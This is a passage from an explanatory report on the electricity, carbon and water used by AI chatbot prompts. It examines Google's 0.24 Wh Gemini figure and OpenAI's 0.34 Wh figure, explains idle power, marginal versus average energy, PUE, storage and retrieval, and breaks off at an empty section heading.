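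The wider boundary therefore accounts for more of the gap than the sampling does. To convert a GPU-only reading into a full one, 1.7 is the appropriate multiplier if the reading comes from a service under ordinary traffic, at least in buildings like Google's. If it comes from a benchmark running at full load, something closer to 2.4 may be right. The extra factor of 1.4 is only a rough guide, because a data center can have low energy per prompt for reasons other than busy chips, such as newer hardware or easier prompts.

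### What Google leaves out

Google's rule is to count the significant energy uses that it controls, meaning those it could change. That rule excludes several things:

- **External networks.** They carry the prompt to the edge of Google's own network, and Google doesn't control them.
- **Users' phones and computers.** Google doesn't control these either.
- **Networks inside the data center.** Google does control these, but it estimates that their energy is negligible for a text prompt. Traffic between accelerators in the same machine does count.
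- **Training.** The study concerns the energy of serving prompts, and Google leaves training to future work.
- **Data storage.** Google groups it with training and gives no separate reason.

Google's reason for leaving out training is reasonable as long as nobody takes 0.24 Wh to be the full energy use of AI. Leaving out storage is harder to justify, because a chatbot reads saved conversations and uploaded files while answering. The claim about internal networks could well be right, but Mytton points out that Google published no upper limit for their energy use. The PUE doesn't cover them either.

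The study also covers only one product. Mytton notes that it leaves out the AI answers in Google Search and the Gemini models that Google sells to software developers. He asks whether it includes data centers that other companies run for Google, such as the one behind its London cloud region.

The study covers only text prompts in the Gemini app. Savannah Goodman, who heads Google's advanced energy labs, told reporters that people had asked most consistently about text, and that there was little agreement on how to measure even that, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*. The climate writer Ketan Joshi counters in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* that a company able to meter text this precisely could do the same for images and video, and that Google left them out because they use a sizeable part of the energy.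 He is probably right that Google could measure them, but his explanation of why it didn't is a guess, since nobody outside the company knows how many images and videos Gemini makes.

### The prompt in the middle

Google finds the median energy per prompt by ranking models, because no meter measures individual prompts. For each day, it calculates each model's average energy per prompt and orders the models from lowest to highest. It then counts the prompts each model served, in that order, until it reaches half the day's total. The average for the model that served the halfway prompt becomes the day's median, and Google calculates the monthly figure from the daily medians.

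An invented example shows how this works. Suppose an assistant runs three models:

- a small one that averages 0.10 Wh and answers 30% of prompts
- a medium one that averages 0.24 Wh and answers 45%
- a large one that averages 2 Wh and answers 25%

The medium model handles the median prompt, so the published figure is 0.24 Wh. The mean over all prompts is 0.64 Wh. If the large model's energy doubled, the mean would rise to 1.14 Wh and the published figure would stay the same. If the small model's share of prompts grew to 51%, the published figure would drop to 0.10 Wh, although no model had become more efficient.

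Google's median is therefore partly an average. A few long prompts raise the middle model's average above what most of its prompts use, so 0.24 Wh may well be more than the true median prompt uses. It's also lower than the mean for all prompts, probably by a lot. Elsworth and colleagues write that models with little traffic and prompts with many tokens use a disproportionate share of the energy. In Crownhart's *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy* (2025), Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave the example of feeding dozens of books to Gemini and asking for a detailed synopsis.

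The paper doesn't report how uneven the distribution is. Mytton wanted the energy use of the 90th and 99th percentile prompts and a figure per token. Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside, criticized Google for leaving out the length of the median prompt, as Calma reported in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*. Without a length, nobody can check 0.24 Wh against the calculations in the previous section, which all start from token counts. If the median prompt has a 150-token answer, Gemini is about as efficient as those estimates suggest, but if the answer has 600 tokens, it is much more efficient.

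The paper includes the supporting models, but it also doesn't explain how it adds their energy to that of the model that writes the answer. If the routing models are ranked separately, their many low-energy passes would lower the median.

Crownhart points out that Google also didn't reveal how many queries Gemini receives each day, a figure that would let outsiders estimate Gemini's total energy use. They would also need the mean energy per prompt, because multiplying the median by the number of prompts doesn't give the total. Google must have both figures, since its method starts from total energy and total prompts. Elsworth and colleagues give no reason for withholding the count, and Google declined to answer a list of questions from Calma on the record.

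### Carbon and water

Some of the strongest criticism of the study concerns its figures for carbon and water, which Google derives from the energy figure. For carbon, it multiplies the energy by the emissions per unit of electricity, then adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware:

emissions per prompt = energy per prompt × emissions factor + hardware emissions ÷ number of prompts

The dispute is about the emissions factor. Google uses a market-based factor, which gives a company credit for the clean electricity it buys. A location-based factor reflects the power plants that supply the grids where the data centers are. For 2024, Google's market-based factor was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour and its location-based factor was 345. Including hardware, a median prompt causes about 0.033 grams of carbon dioxide with the market-based factor, which Google rounds to 0.03, and about 0.09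 grams with the location-based factor.

Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, who made the 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT, told Calma that Google should have published both figures, as the usual greenhouse gas accounting standards recommend. Mytton thinks the market-based figure is justifiable for an average across a worldwide fleet, but he too would have liked to see the other one. The omission does limited harm because the paper gives both emissions factors, so anyone can calculate the missing figure. But readers can't calculate a figure for a particular place, which people living near a data center would need.

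For water, Google counts the 0.26 milliliters per prompt that its data centers consume for cooling, but not what power plants consume to make the electricity. The writer Andy Masley added the power plants' share in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, a response to Calma's article. Using an American average of 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour, he estimated a total of about 1.6 milliliters. He had rounded Google's energy figure of 0.24 Wh up to 0.3 Wh, and without the rounding the total is about 1.3 milliliters. Masley defends Google for stating its boundary openly, but he accepts one of Ren's complaints, that Google compared its cooling-only figure with an estimate of Ren's that included power plants. Mukherjee revisited the argument in November 2026 in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

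None of this changes the 0.24 Wh figure. Because the figure has a clear boundary, critics and defenders could both put a number on what it left out, which makes disagreements easier to settle.

### Altman's 0.34 watt-hours

Outsiders can't do the same with OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per query. In his June 2025 blog post, Sam Altman compared it to what an oven uses in a little over a second, but he gave no method or breakdown. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton hoped that a real number would end much higher estimates, but added that a lot was missing.

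Google's breakdown gives some idea of how much the unstated boundary of ChatGPT's 0.34 Wh figure could matter. If the figure already covers hosts, idle machines and buildings, it needs no adjustment. If it covers only the accelerators, Google's ratio of 1.7 would raise it to about 0.58 Wh. If it also came from machines running at their best, the factor of 2.4 would raise it to about 0.8 Wh. All three are small amounts of electricity, but ChatGPT could look slightly or several times more energy-intensive than Gemini depending on which is right.

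Altman gave a water figure of 0.000085 gallons per query, or about 0.32 milliliters, which works out to 0.95 liters per kilowatt-hour. The water figure probably covers only cooling, since Google's data centers consume 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour for cooling, while American power plants consume several times as much. This is weak evidence that his energy figure covers the whole computer system, including the host, because a company multiplying its energy by a data center's cooling rate would most naturally start from that total.

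Altman wrote "average," which usually means a mean, while Google's figure is a median. If ChatGPT's queries are as uneven as Gemini's, its median would be below Altman's 0.34 Wh, and the two services might be closer in energy use than they look. Altman also didn't explain whether a query is one user prompt or one request. BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* notes that it is also unclear whether the average covers all of ChatGPT's models or just one.

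### A 33-fold fall in a year

Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. That implies the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than twice the 3 Wh that De Vries estimated for ChatGPT in 2023. So at least one major chatbot once used as much energy per prompt as the older, more alarming estimates suggested.

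Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Together they make about 32, which is consistent with 33 given rounding. Several techniques could contribute to the first factor, including the mixture-of-experts design and distillation, which trains a small model, such as Gemini Flash, to imitate a larger one. Another is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, which takes fewer steps than having the large model write each one. Google also stores numbers in shorter formats, and it moves models between machines as demand shifts so that fewer accelerators are idle. It credits its newer chips as well, but the two published factors already account for almost all of the 33, so the chips' effect would have to be small unless Google counts it under better models.

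Google's median is the average for a single model, so it can fall sharply when the middle prompt moves to a smaller model. A user who got an answer from a large model in 2024 and from a distilled one in 2025 used far less electricity the second time, and Google maintains that the answers also improved. But a 33-fold fall in the median doesn't mean that every model became 33 times more efficient, or that Gemini's total energy per prompt fell by that much. The most energy-intensive prompts could have used even more energy without changing the median. Vahdat and Dean caution that the figure will change as new models arrive and as people use chatbots differently.

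The carbon footprint fell further, by a factor of 44, and part of that fall depends on the accounting. Google's market-based emissions factor dropped from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour between the two years it used, a factor of 1.4, while the location-based factor dropped only from 366 to 345. With the location-based factor, emissions from the electricity for a median prompt would have fallen about 35-fold, almost entirely because of lower energy use. Google reports a 47-fold drop.

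### Old figures for newer models

In 2026, Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* still repeated the 2025 study's 33-fold and 44-fold reductions and its comparison with nine seconds of television. According to The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the company's 2026 environmental report also repeats the two reductions and shows that Google's total electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025. A 33-fold fall in one year is a good reason to distrust a figure that is more than a year old. It could be too high, because newer models may use less energy per token, or too low, because they may write many more tokens.

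OpenAI's figure has also become dated. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) was still quoting Altman's 0.34 Wh and noted that he had published it before GPT-5's release. BGR cites outside estimates that GPT-5 could use up to 8.6 times as much energy per query as GPT-4, and notes that OpenAI had shared no figure for the new model. These estimates rest on the same kind of inference as those of Jegham and colleagues, so the 8.6 is uncertain, but an increase is plausible for a model that can reason at length before it answers.

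Joshi wrote in 2025 that when pressed for more information about its energy use, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, supplied one of Masley's posts about the environmental effects of ChatGPT.

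## Idle machines and facility load: the extra request versus the average request

Google's 0.24 Wh includes 0.02 Wh for idle machines, which would have used that electricity whether or not any one person had sent a prompt. Someone who wants to know how much electricity Gemini uses should count it. Someone who wants to know what their own prompt changed should leave it out, along with the power that working machines would draw anyway. These are different quantities. If E(n) is the energy a service uses over some period to answer n requests, then:

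- average energy = E(n) ÷ n
- marginal energy = E(n + 1) − E(n)

The published per-request figures are all averages.

### A half-empty bus

Suppose a 40-seat bus burns 11.4 liters of diesel on its route when empty, and each passenger adds 0.03 liters. With 20 passengers it burns 12 liters, an average of 0.6 liters each. If one of them had walked, the bus would have burned 0.03 liters less, a twentieth of the average.

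On a full bus the average falls to about 0.32 liters per passenger, while the marginal figure stays at 0.03. The average depends on how many other people are on board, which a passenger can't control. The bus company can't use the marginal figure to plan its fuel purchases, because twenty passengers at 0.03 liters each account for only 0.6 of the 12 liters.

### One server at four loads

A server behaves like the bus if its power rises in a straight line with its load. It draws some power while idle, and each request adds a fixed amount of energy. With the building's overhead included, the average is:

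average energy = PUE × (marginal energy + idle power × time ÷ requests)

Here the marginal energy is the extra energy at the server, and the last term divides the idle power among however many requests arrive.

Suppose a server idles at 2 kilowatts and draws 7 kilowatts at its maximum of 7 requests per second, figures close to those of the eight-H100 server in the earlier calculation. Ignoring PUE, the requests account for 5 of the 7 kilowatts, so each one adds 5,000 ÷ 7 = 714 joules, or 0.20 Wh.

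| Load | Requests per second | Server power | Marginal energy | Share of idle power | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 7 kW | 0.20 Wh | 0.08 Wh | 0.28 Wh |
| 50% | 3.5 | 4.5 kW | 0.20 Wh | 0.16 Wh | 0.36 Wh |
| 25% | 1.75 | 3.25 kW | 0.20 Wh | 0.32 Wh | 0.52 Wh |
| 10% | 0.7 | 2.5 kW | 0.20 Wh | 0.79 Wh | 0.99 Wh |

The average more than triples from the first row to the last, even though the model, hardware and text are the same in every row.

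Subtracting Google's 0.02 Wh for idle machines from its per-request figure wouldn't give the energy used by one extra request, because its figures for active machines also include fixed load like this server's 2 kilowatts. Google hasn't published enough data to separate out that fixed load.

### What an idle server draws

The assumed 2 kilowatts agrees with the best available measurements. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, a share taken from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. For a 10.2-kilowatt server with eight H100s, that is 2.04 kilowatts.

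Commercial servers may draw more than 20% of their rated power when idle. Industry experts told the Berkeley team that operators often change the factory power settings so that servers can respond quickly, and suggested that idle power could reach 50% of the rating. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed the 20% figure but couldn't say whether it holds once customers manage the machines. The team used 20% in its main forecast and 30% in a high-energy scenario.

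The table below applies all three shares, rounded, to the illustrative server, which still draws 7 kilowatts at full load.

| Idle power | Marginal energy | Average at 100% load | Average at 25% | Average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kW (20%) | 0.20 Wh | 0.28 Wh | 0.52 Wh | 0.99 Wh |
| 3 kW (30%) | 0.16 Wh | 0.28 Wh | 0.63 Wh | 1.35 Wh |
| 5 kW (50%) | 0.08 Wh | 0.28 Wh | 0.87 Wh | 2.06 Wh |

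Higher idle power raises the average energy per request but lowers the marginal energy, which is the energy one extra request adds, because less of the server's power depends on requests. A server that wastes a lot of electricity can therefore have a low marginal figure.

Much of a server's idle power comes from its GPUs. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured an H100 at 72 watts with no program loaded and 122 watts with one loaded but doing nothing. The newer B200 drew 182 and 234 watts, respectively. Eight loaded H100s therefore draw about 1 kilowatt while idle, and eight loaded B200s almost 1.9 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server.

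The size of the model barely affects idle power, which changed by less than 1 watt as Vadari filled an H100's memory from empty to 64 gigabytes, because memory chips refresh all their cells whether or not they hold data. The increase comes from the clock speed, which an Nvidia GPU raises to the maximum when a program opens a session and keeps there even with no work to do. Vadari found that a setting in Nvidia's recent drivers removes nearly all the extra draw on four types of GPU. With the setting on, the first request after a pause took about 150 milliseconds longer on an H100, and later requests ran at normal speed.

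Vadari estimates that the extra draw wastes about 460 gigawatt-hours a year across the world's data-center GPUs. The plausible range is wide, from 92 to 1,766 gigawatt-hours, because nobody knows how many GPUs are running or how often they are idle. Even the high end is under 1% of the 192 terawatt-hours that the Berkeley team estimates US data centers used in 2024.

### Why the true curve bends

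Power use on real servers doesn't rise in a straight line with load, because servers process requests together in batches. Chung and colleagues divide a chip's power into static power, which it draws at all times, and dynamic power, which rises with calculation and memory traffic. A chip writing a single answer has to read the model's active parameters from memory for every token, which takes a lot of power and produces little text. A second answer in the same batch can use the same parameters, so it adds much less energy than the first.

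In Caravaca and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a single prompt run alone used 21.7 Wh, while each additional prompt in a batch of 100 added only about 0.39 Wh. Dividing the energy by the running time gives an average GPU power of about 5.1 kilowatts for one prompt and 7.4 kilowatts for a hundred.

If the illustrative server behaved this way, its average energy per request at low load would be higher than the straight-line estimate. Suppose each answer takes 15 seconds. At 10% load the server receives 0.7 requests per second, so it has about ten answers in progress and is almost never idle. If it drew 5 kilowatts at that load rather than 2.5, it would use an average of about 2 Wh per request instead of 1. Each further request would join a batch already in progress and add about 0.09 Wh, less than half the straight-line figure.

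An extra request's energy advantage over the average request shrinks as the chip fills up. Chung and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model on one B200 used 0.209 joules per token in batches of 128 and 0.151 in batches of 512. Those figures imply that each answer added between the two sizes used about 0.13 joules per token, close to the average at the larger size. The chips' marginal and average energy therefore differ little in a busy service and most on lightly loaded machines.

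When a server is full, a new request has to wait or go to another machine. If that machine was idle, the request increases energy use far more than one that joins a batch.

### Why operators keep spare capacity

Operators could avoid most of this waste if requests arrived at a steady rate, but people use chatbots more at some hours than others. Smith and colleagues explain that operators size their inference servers for peak demand, which leaves them lightly loaded the rest of the time. They had earlier assumed that these servers ran at 40% of their maximum on average, but lowered the assumption after several industry experts told them it was too high. It now reaches only 20% in 2030. They caution that no public measurements yet confirm either number.

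At 20% load, the illustrative server's average is 0.60 Wh, three times its marginal energy.

Machines sit idle for reasons other than daily peaks. Elsworth and colleagues mention machines that Google keeps in reserve for failures and others that are briefly idle while switching workloads. Responding quickly also takes spare capacity, because new requests have to wait when a server's batch is full.

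Idle energy per request is highest for rarely used models. A server like the illustrative one, reserved for a model that gets ten requests an hour, would use 2,000 Wh each hour just idling, or 200 Wh per request.

An operator can unload such a model and reload it when someone asks for it. Vadari gives a formula for how long a model has to be idle before unloading saves energy:

break-even time = power while loading × loading time ÷ extra power while loaded

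Vadari estimates that loading a 70-billion-parameter model onto an H100 draws 300 watts for 45 seconds. Keeping it loaded draws an extra 50 watts, so about four and a half minutes of idling uses as much energy as reloading. Unloading therefore saves energy if the model gets fewer than about 13 requests an hour.

The formula leaves out the 45 seconds the next user has to wait for the model to load. It also leaves out the power the machine keeps using after the model is unloaded. The empty GPU still draws 72 watts and the host keeps running, so unloading saves only the extra 50 watts. Larger savings require giving the machine other work or turning it off.

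### How often accelerators are idle

The most detailed recent measurements come from a university, where Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power and activity of 756 GPUs every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. Their paper, *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, counts a GPU as execution-idle when it has a program loaded but its computing and memory activity stay below 5%, with little data traffic, for at least five seconds. In jobs lasting two hours or more, GPUs spent about a fifth of their running time in this state and used 10.7% of their energy there.

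The share was much higher for GPUs that answered requests from users. They spent 61% of the time loaded but inactive, and those periods used 48% of their energy, compared with 6% for training jobs. Lei and colleagues also found in a test that the GPUs still hadn't lowered their own clocks after 2,048 seconds, or 34 minutes.

A university's models get far fewer requests than ChatGPT, so the team also replayed public records of request times and lengths from commercial services. They ran a 13-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's L40S GPUs, reduced the traffic to fit their smaller set of machines, and counted every gap between requests.

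| Replayed traffic | Time loaded but inactive | Share of GPU energy |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, coding | 76% | 65% |
| BurstGPT (derived from OpenAI traffic), chat | 72% | 52% |
| Azure, chat | 29% | 17% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 18% | 8% |
| Qwen, chat | 14% | 7% |

Coding requests in the Azure records were short, so each GPU finished quickly and then waited. Reasoning requests kept the GPUs busy longer.

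These shares are probably too high for the largest chatbots. The typical gap between requests to a GPU was four to eight seconds, whereas a server for a popular model may receive several requests every second. The L40S also draws an unusually large amount of extra power to keep a program loaded, 67 watts in Vadari's tests, or 19% of its rated power, compared with 7% for the H100. The replay used a fixed number of GPUs, although some operators add and remove machines as demand changes. On the other hand, the figures leave out idle GPUs with no program loaded.

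Idle machines account for about a tenth of Google's energy per prompt, which is at the low end of the replayed range even though the figure includes hosts. Google has much more traffic and moves models between machines as demand shifts. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026), companies' own deployments can have long idle periods, so a company running its own chatbot on a few servers is probably nearer the top of the range.

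Sending the work to fewer machines saves energy but slows some responses. Lei and colleagues concentrated the Azure coding requests on two or four of eight GPUs instead of spreading them evenly. The GPUs' total energy use fell to 56% of its previous level, but the slowest 5% of requests took at least 80% longer.

### Microsoft's factor of 1.31

Oviedo and colleagues scale up to a whole fleet by multiplying by 1.31, the product of 1.08 for uneven demand, 1.10 for networking and 1.10 for spare machines.

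For uneven demand, they assume that load rises and falls smoothly over the day between 50 and 100%, averaging 75%. Their server draws 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at its peak:

- energy per day at full load: 11.3 × 24 = 271.2 kilowatt-hours
- energy per day at 75% average load: (2.7 + 8.6 × 0.75) × 24 = 219.6 kilowatt-hours
- ratio: 219.6 ÷ 271.2 = 0.81
- factor: 0.81 ÷ 0.75 = 1.08

The server does 75% of the work for 81% of the energy, so each request uses 8% more. These figures are also based on a straight-line relationship between load and power, so only the average load matters, not the shape of the daily curve.

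The networking factor comes from an Nvidia reference design in which switches use about 8% of the computing equipment's peak power. Oviedo and colleagues round this up to 10%, then add another 10% for machines held ready for failures and surges. By their figures, an idle server uses 64.8 kilowatt-hours a day, so 10% extra energy covers roughly one idle spare for every three working servers, which is a generous allowance for redundancy alone.

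Microsoft's researchers may know their own company's servers well, but their average load of 75% is an assumption, and a much less cautious one. If inference servers average 20%, as Smith and colleagues expect for 2030, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.96 for uneven demand instead of 1.08. The choice between 20% and 75% affects the 1.31 more than anything else in the calculation, and nobody outside the companies can say which is closer without measurements from commercial fleets.

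The factor is meant for the total energy of many queries, so it also shouldn't be used to turn the 0.31 Wh median into 0.41 Wh for a typical query.

### The building's fixed load

The building also has a fixed load, because cooling systems, transformers and backup power use some electricity even when the servers do little. IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness* notes that PUE depends on how efficient the transformers, backup supplies and distribution units are at the loads they normally carry.

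Those loads are often low because of backup power. According to Flexential, a data center operator, most electrical equipment is more efficient at higher loads, but a site with two complete sets of backup supplies normally runs them at 50% of capacity. Sharing one spare unit among three working ones raises that to 75%.

To see the effect on PUE, suppose a site can hold 10 megawatts of computing equipment and uses 2 megawatts of overhead when full, with half of the overhead fixed and half proportional to the computing load.

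| Computing power | Overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2.0 MW | 12.0 MW | 1.2 |
| 5 MW | 1.5 MW | 6.5 MW | 1.3 |
| 2 MW | 1.2 MW | 3.2 MW | 1.6 |

New data centres often start nearly empty. Asperitas' *What is PUE in a datacentre* explains that while customers are still moving in, fixed overhead can push the measured PUE well above the value the designers calculated for a full building.

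In this example, each extra kilowatt of computing adds 0.1 kilowatts of overhead, however full the site is. The computing energy of an extra request should therefore be multiplied by 1.1, even at a nearly empty site with a PUE of 1.6. The formula's single PUE is right for the average request, but it overstates the overhead of an extra one because it includes the site's fixed overhead.

An idle server's power counts as computing in PUE, so the ratio doesn't show whether the servers are doing anything useful. If the site at 5 megawatts switched off 3 megawatts of idle servers, its total would fall by about half, from 6.5 to 3.2 megawatts, while its PUE would worsen from 1.3 to 1.6.

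Estimates of AI's energy consumption assume very different PUEs. Sustainable AI Group's CLEER dashboard uses a default of 1.45, which makes every figure a third higher than Google's 1.09 would. Smith and colleagues also arrive at 1.45 for the United States in 2024, but that is the average for all data centers, including those that run ordinary business software. Their model gives 1.145 for sites that house AI equipment, many of which use efficient liquid cooling. That is a better default for a chatbot in a large cloud, though it comes from simulations rather than measurements.

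| PUE | Illustrative server at full load | At 25% load |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (Google) | 0.30 Wh | 0.56 Wh |
| 1.145 (US sites serving AI) | 0.32 Wh | 0.59 Wh |
| 1.45 (all US data centers) | 0.40 Wh | 0.75 Wh |

Using the national average PUE instead of Google's raises the energy per request by a third. Dropping from full load to a quarter of it raises the energy by 86%, so an estimate that states its PUE but not its load omits the more important number.

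### Today's request and next year's servers

The argument for using marginal energy is that it measures how much a decision changes energy use. The machines are already on, so not sending a prompt tonight saves 0.20 Wh on a lightly loaded server, not the average of 0.52 Wh. The average can also mislead people into avoiding quiet hours, when it is highest, even though requests then use capacity that would otherwise be wasted.

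Average energy is useful because it accounts for all the electricity a server uses. At 25% load, the illustrative server draws 3.25 kilowatts, of which the marginal energy of its requests accounts for 1.25. If every user counted only marginal energy, 62% of the electricity would be attributed to nobody, even though the server is running only because people use it. Anyone estimating a service's consumption, or dividing it among customers, needs a measure that adds up to the total.

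The marginal figure also assumes a fixed number of servers, which is reasonable over a day but not over several years. When the bus is full, passenger 41 needs a second bus, and the marginal fuel jumps from 0.03 liters to more than 11. A single chatbot request almost never makes an operator buy a server, but a lasting rise in demand does. If demand doubles with the same daily pattern, the operator needs about twice as many servers, and they use about twice as much energy while idle. The long-run marginal energy of a request, meaning the extra energy once the fleet has grown to match demand, therefore approaches the average, which is 0.52 Wh for a fleet of the illustrative servers at 25% load.

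In the long run, the energy used by an extra request may stay somewhat below the average. New servers tend to use less energy per token than old ones, and B200s usually use less than H100s. Some of the load also doesn't grow with demand. For example, a rarely used model takes up the same machine whether it gets ten requests an hour or a hundred. Larger services can also keep their servers busier, because changes in demand from many users partly cancel out. Whether the long-run figure should include training new models depends on whether growing use leads companies to train more of them.

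Timing matters too, since only demand at the peak requires new machines. Suppose an operator adds enough capacity for one more request per second at the busiest hour. That takes a seventh of an illustrative server, whose idle power adds up to about 6.9 kilowatt-hours a day. The long-run energy of each new request then depends on when the requests come:

- **Only in the peak hour:** 3,600 requests a day share the extra idle energy, and each uses about 2.1 Wh.
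- **Evenly around the clock:** 86,400 requests share it, and each uses 0.28 Wh.
- **Only in quiet hours:** no new capacity is needed, and each request uses 0.20 Wh.

These figures assume that the new capacity sits idle outside the hours when the extra requests arrive. Lei and colleagues point to systems that fill this idle time with offline jobs, which can wait, on the same GPUs that serve live requests. Where operators do this, much of the idle energy counts toward the offline work instead, and the peak-hour figure falls.

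## Stored data and retrieval

Storage is a fixed load too, and Google left it out of its 0.24 Wh figure. Stored data can also increase the energy used for the answer itself, because the model has to process any text the chatbot looks up and adds to the input.

### What a service keeps

A company that trains and runs a language model stores several kinds of data:

- **Training text.** This includes raw web pages, filtered versions and backup copies. The final text is compact. Ten trillion tokens at about four bytes each fill 40 terabytes.
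- **Checkpoints.** Engineers save snapshots of a model during training so that they can restart after a failure. With the extra numbers that training needs, a snapshot takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or nearly 5 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.
- **Conversation history.** A billion exchanges a day of 1,000 tokens each add about 4 terabytes a day, or 1.5 petabytes a year.
- **Logs.** Operators record requests, errors and the state of their machines.
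- **Search indexes.** These let a chatbot find relevant documents quickly.
- **Saved model states.** An operator can keep the key-value cache from a long input, so that the model doesn't have to read the same text again.

The energy for all of this, per request, is:

storage energy per request = watts per terabyte × terabytes × hours ÷ requests in those hours

Suppose a service keeps 30 petabytes (30,000 terabytes) on drives that draw 1 watt per terabyte. The drives draw 30 kilowatts around the clock, or about 263 megawatt-hours a year. With a billion requests a day, that is 0.0007 Wh per request, about a quarter of a percent of the energy of a typical answer. With a million requests a day, it is 0.7 Wh, more than twice the energy of the answer. Storage energy is therefore negligible for a large chatbot, but not for a developer with a big archive and few users. A company that only rents a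 model stores far less, because the archive belongs to the developer.

Storing data on hard disks takes roughly one watt per terabyte. A large disk holds 20 to 30 terabytes and draws roughly 5 to 10 watts, or 0.2 to 0.5 watts per terabyte. Operators also keep spare copies. *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's practice of keeping three copies in total, which brings the drives to between 0.5 and 1.5 watts per terabyte of distinct data. The servers that hold the drives add more.

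Solid-state drives are faster than hard disks, but at Meta they held only 9% as much data per watt. At that ratio, the 30 petabytes would take about 330 kilowatts to store, and storage energy would rise to 0.008 Wh per request for the large service and 8 Wh for the small one. The gap has probably narrowed since 2021. Solidigm, which sells high-capacity solid-state drives, argues in *The Incredible Power of Power Efficient Storage* that they now save energy because an operator needs fewer of them.

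At 1 watt per terabyte, storing a 1,000-token exchange for ten years uses about 0.00035 Wh, roughly a thousandth of the energy it took to write the answer. A 4-megabyte photo is a thousand times larger, so storing it for ten years uses about as much energy as writing the answer did.

### Storage's share of data-center electricity

*Energy demand from AI*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts storage systems at around 5% of data centers' electricity use, compared with about 60% for servers and up to 5% for networks. Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2024, so storage used about 21 terawatt-hours. That includes storage for email, videos and business records as well as AI data, and the IEA doesn't give a separate figure for AI. It expects storage and networking equipment together to account for about a tenth of the growth to 2030, and servers with accelerators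 for almost half.

The Berkeley team's total of 192 terawatt-hours for US data centers in 2024 includes storage. If storage used 5% of that, the share the IEA gives, it would come to a little under 10 terawatt-hours. The Berkeley forecast depends much less on storage than on the number of AI servers and how busy they are, and Smith and colleagues mostly changed the assumptions about those servers in their 2026 update.

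Some published shares are far higher. Solidigm cites Meta data in which hard disks used 35% of the power of clusters for recommendation models, and Microsoft data in which storage caused 33% of the operational emissions of an Azure service. Both figures could be correct for those systems, but Solidigm chose them to promote its own drives, and neither describes a chatbot. For language models, *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) adds only 2% to the GPU's energy for storage and network traffic, and this figure is assumed, not measured.

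### Loading data for training

Zhao and colleagues found that storing and preparing the training data for Meta's recommendation models could together draw more power than the GPUs doing the training. These models predict what a user will click on, and they train on records of what users saw and did. Ordinary servers have to read the records from disk, decrypt and decompress them, discard what the model doesn't need and convert the rest into a form that GPUs can use.

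Three models studied at Meta drew on tables of between 2.9 and 29.2 petabytes. Each eight-GPU server needed between 9 and 55 ordinary servers to prepare its data. When Meta tried preparing the data on the GPU server's own CPUs, the GPUs spent 56% of their time waiting. Meta also had to install many more disks than it needed to hold the data, because each disk's read speed was limited.

Language models need much less data for each calculation. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as reading the token. At 40% compute utilization, a server with eight H100s would process roughly 5,000 tokens a second during training, or about 20 kilobytes of text. The most demanding of Meta's three models needed 16.5 gigabytes a second per server, about 800,000 times as much.

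Loading data while training a text model uses a negligible amount of energy. Preparing the data takes more, since developers filter and deduplicate a collection of raw web pages many times larger than the final text. Some now also use accelerators to generate synthetic training data. Training on images and video involves reading far more bytes than training on text.

### How a chatbot looks something up

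Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input. It lets a chatbot answer from recent news or a company's private files, which were not in the model's training data.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, and a small embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. *REIS* (2025) explains that the software can then group the vectors into clusters or link them in a graph, so that later searches check only part of the collection.

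*RAGMark* (2026), a set of tools for measuring retrieval systems, used the 2018 English Wikipedia, split into 9.2 million passages averaging about 216 words. With one 768-number vector per passage and two bytes per number, the index takes about 14 gigabytes, so storing it needs almost no power. Embedding all the text once with a 335-million-parameter model would take an A100 GPU about five hours at 30% utilization and use around 2 kilowatt-hours, or 0.002 watt-hours per question over a million questions. An index of the whole web would take much more energy to build, and the operator must keep updating it.

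When a question arrives, the system goes through these steps:

1. **Write the search query.** According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the system may reword the question, add related terms or split it into several searches. If a language model does this, it costs an extra request.
2. **Embed the query.** The embedding model converts it into a vector. This took about 7 milliseconds in RAGMark's tests.
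3. **Search the index.** The software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's, which took 7 to 27 milliseconds.
4. **Fetch the passages.** The system reads their text from memory or a drive.
5. **Rerank them.** A small model scores each passage against the question, and the system keeps the best few. This step is optional, and it took about 24 milliseconds for ten passages.
6. **Generate the answer.** The language model reads the passages along with the question and writes its reply.

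### The lookup or the reading?

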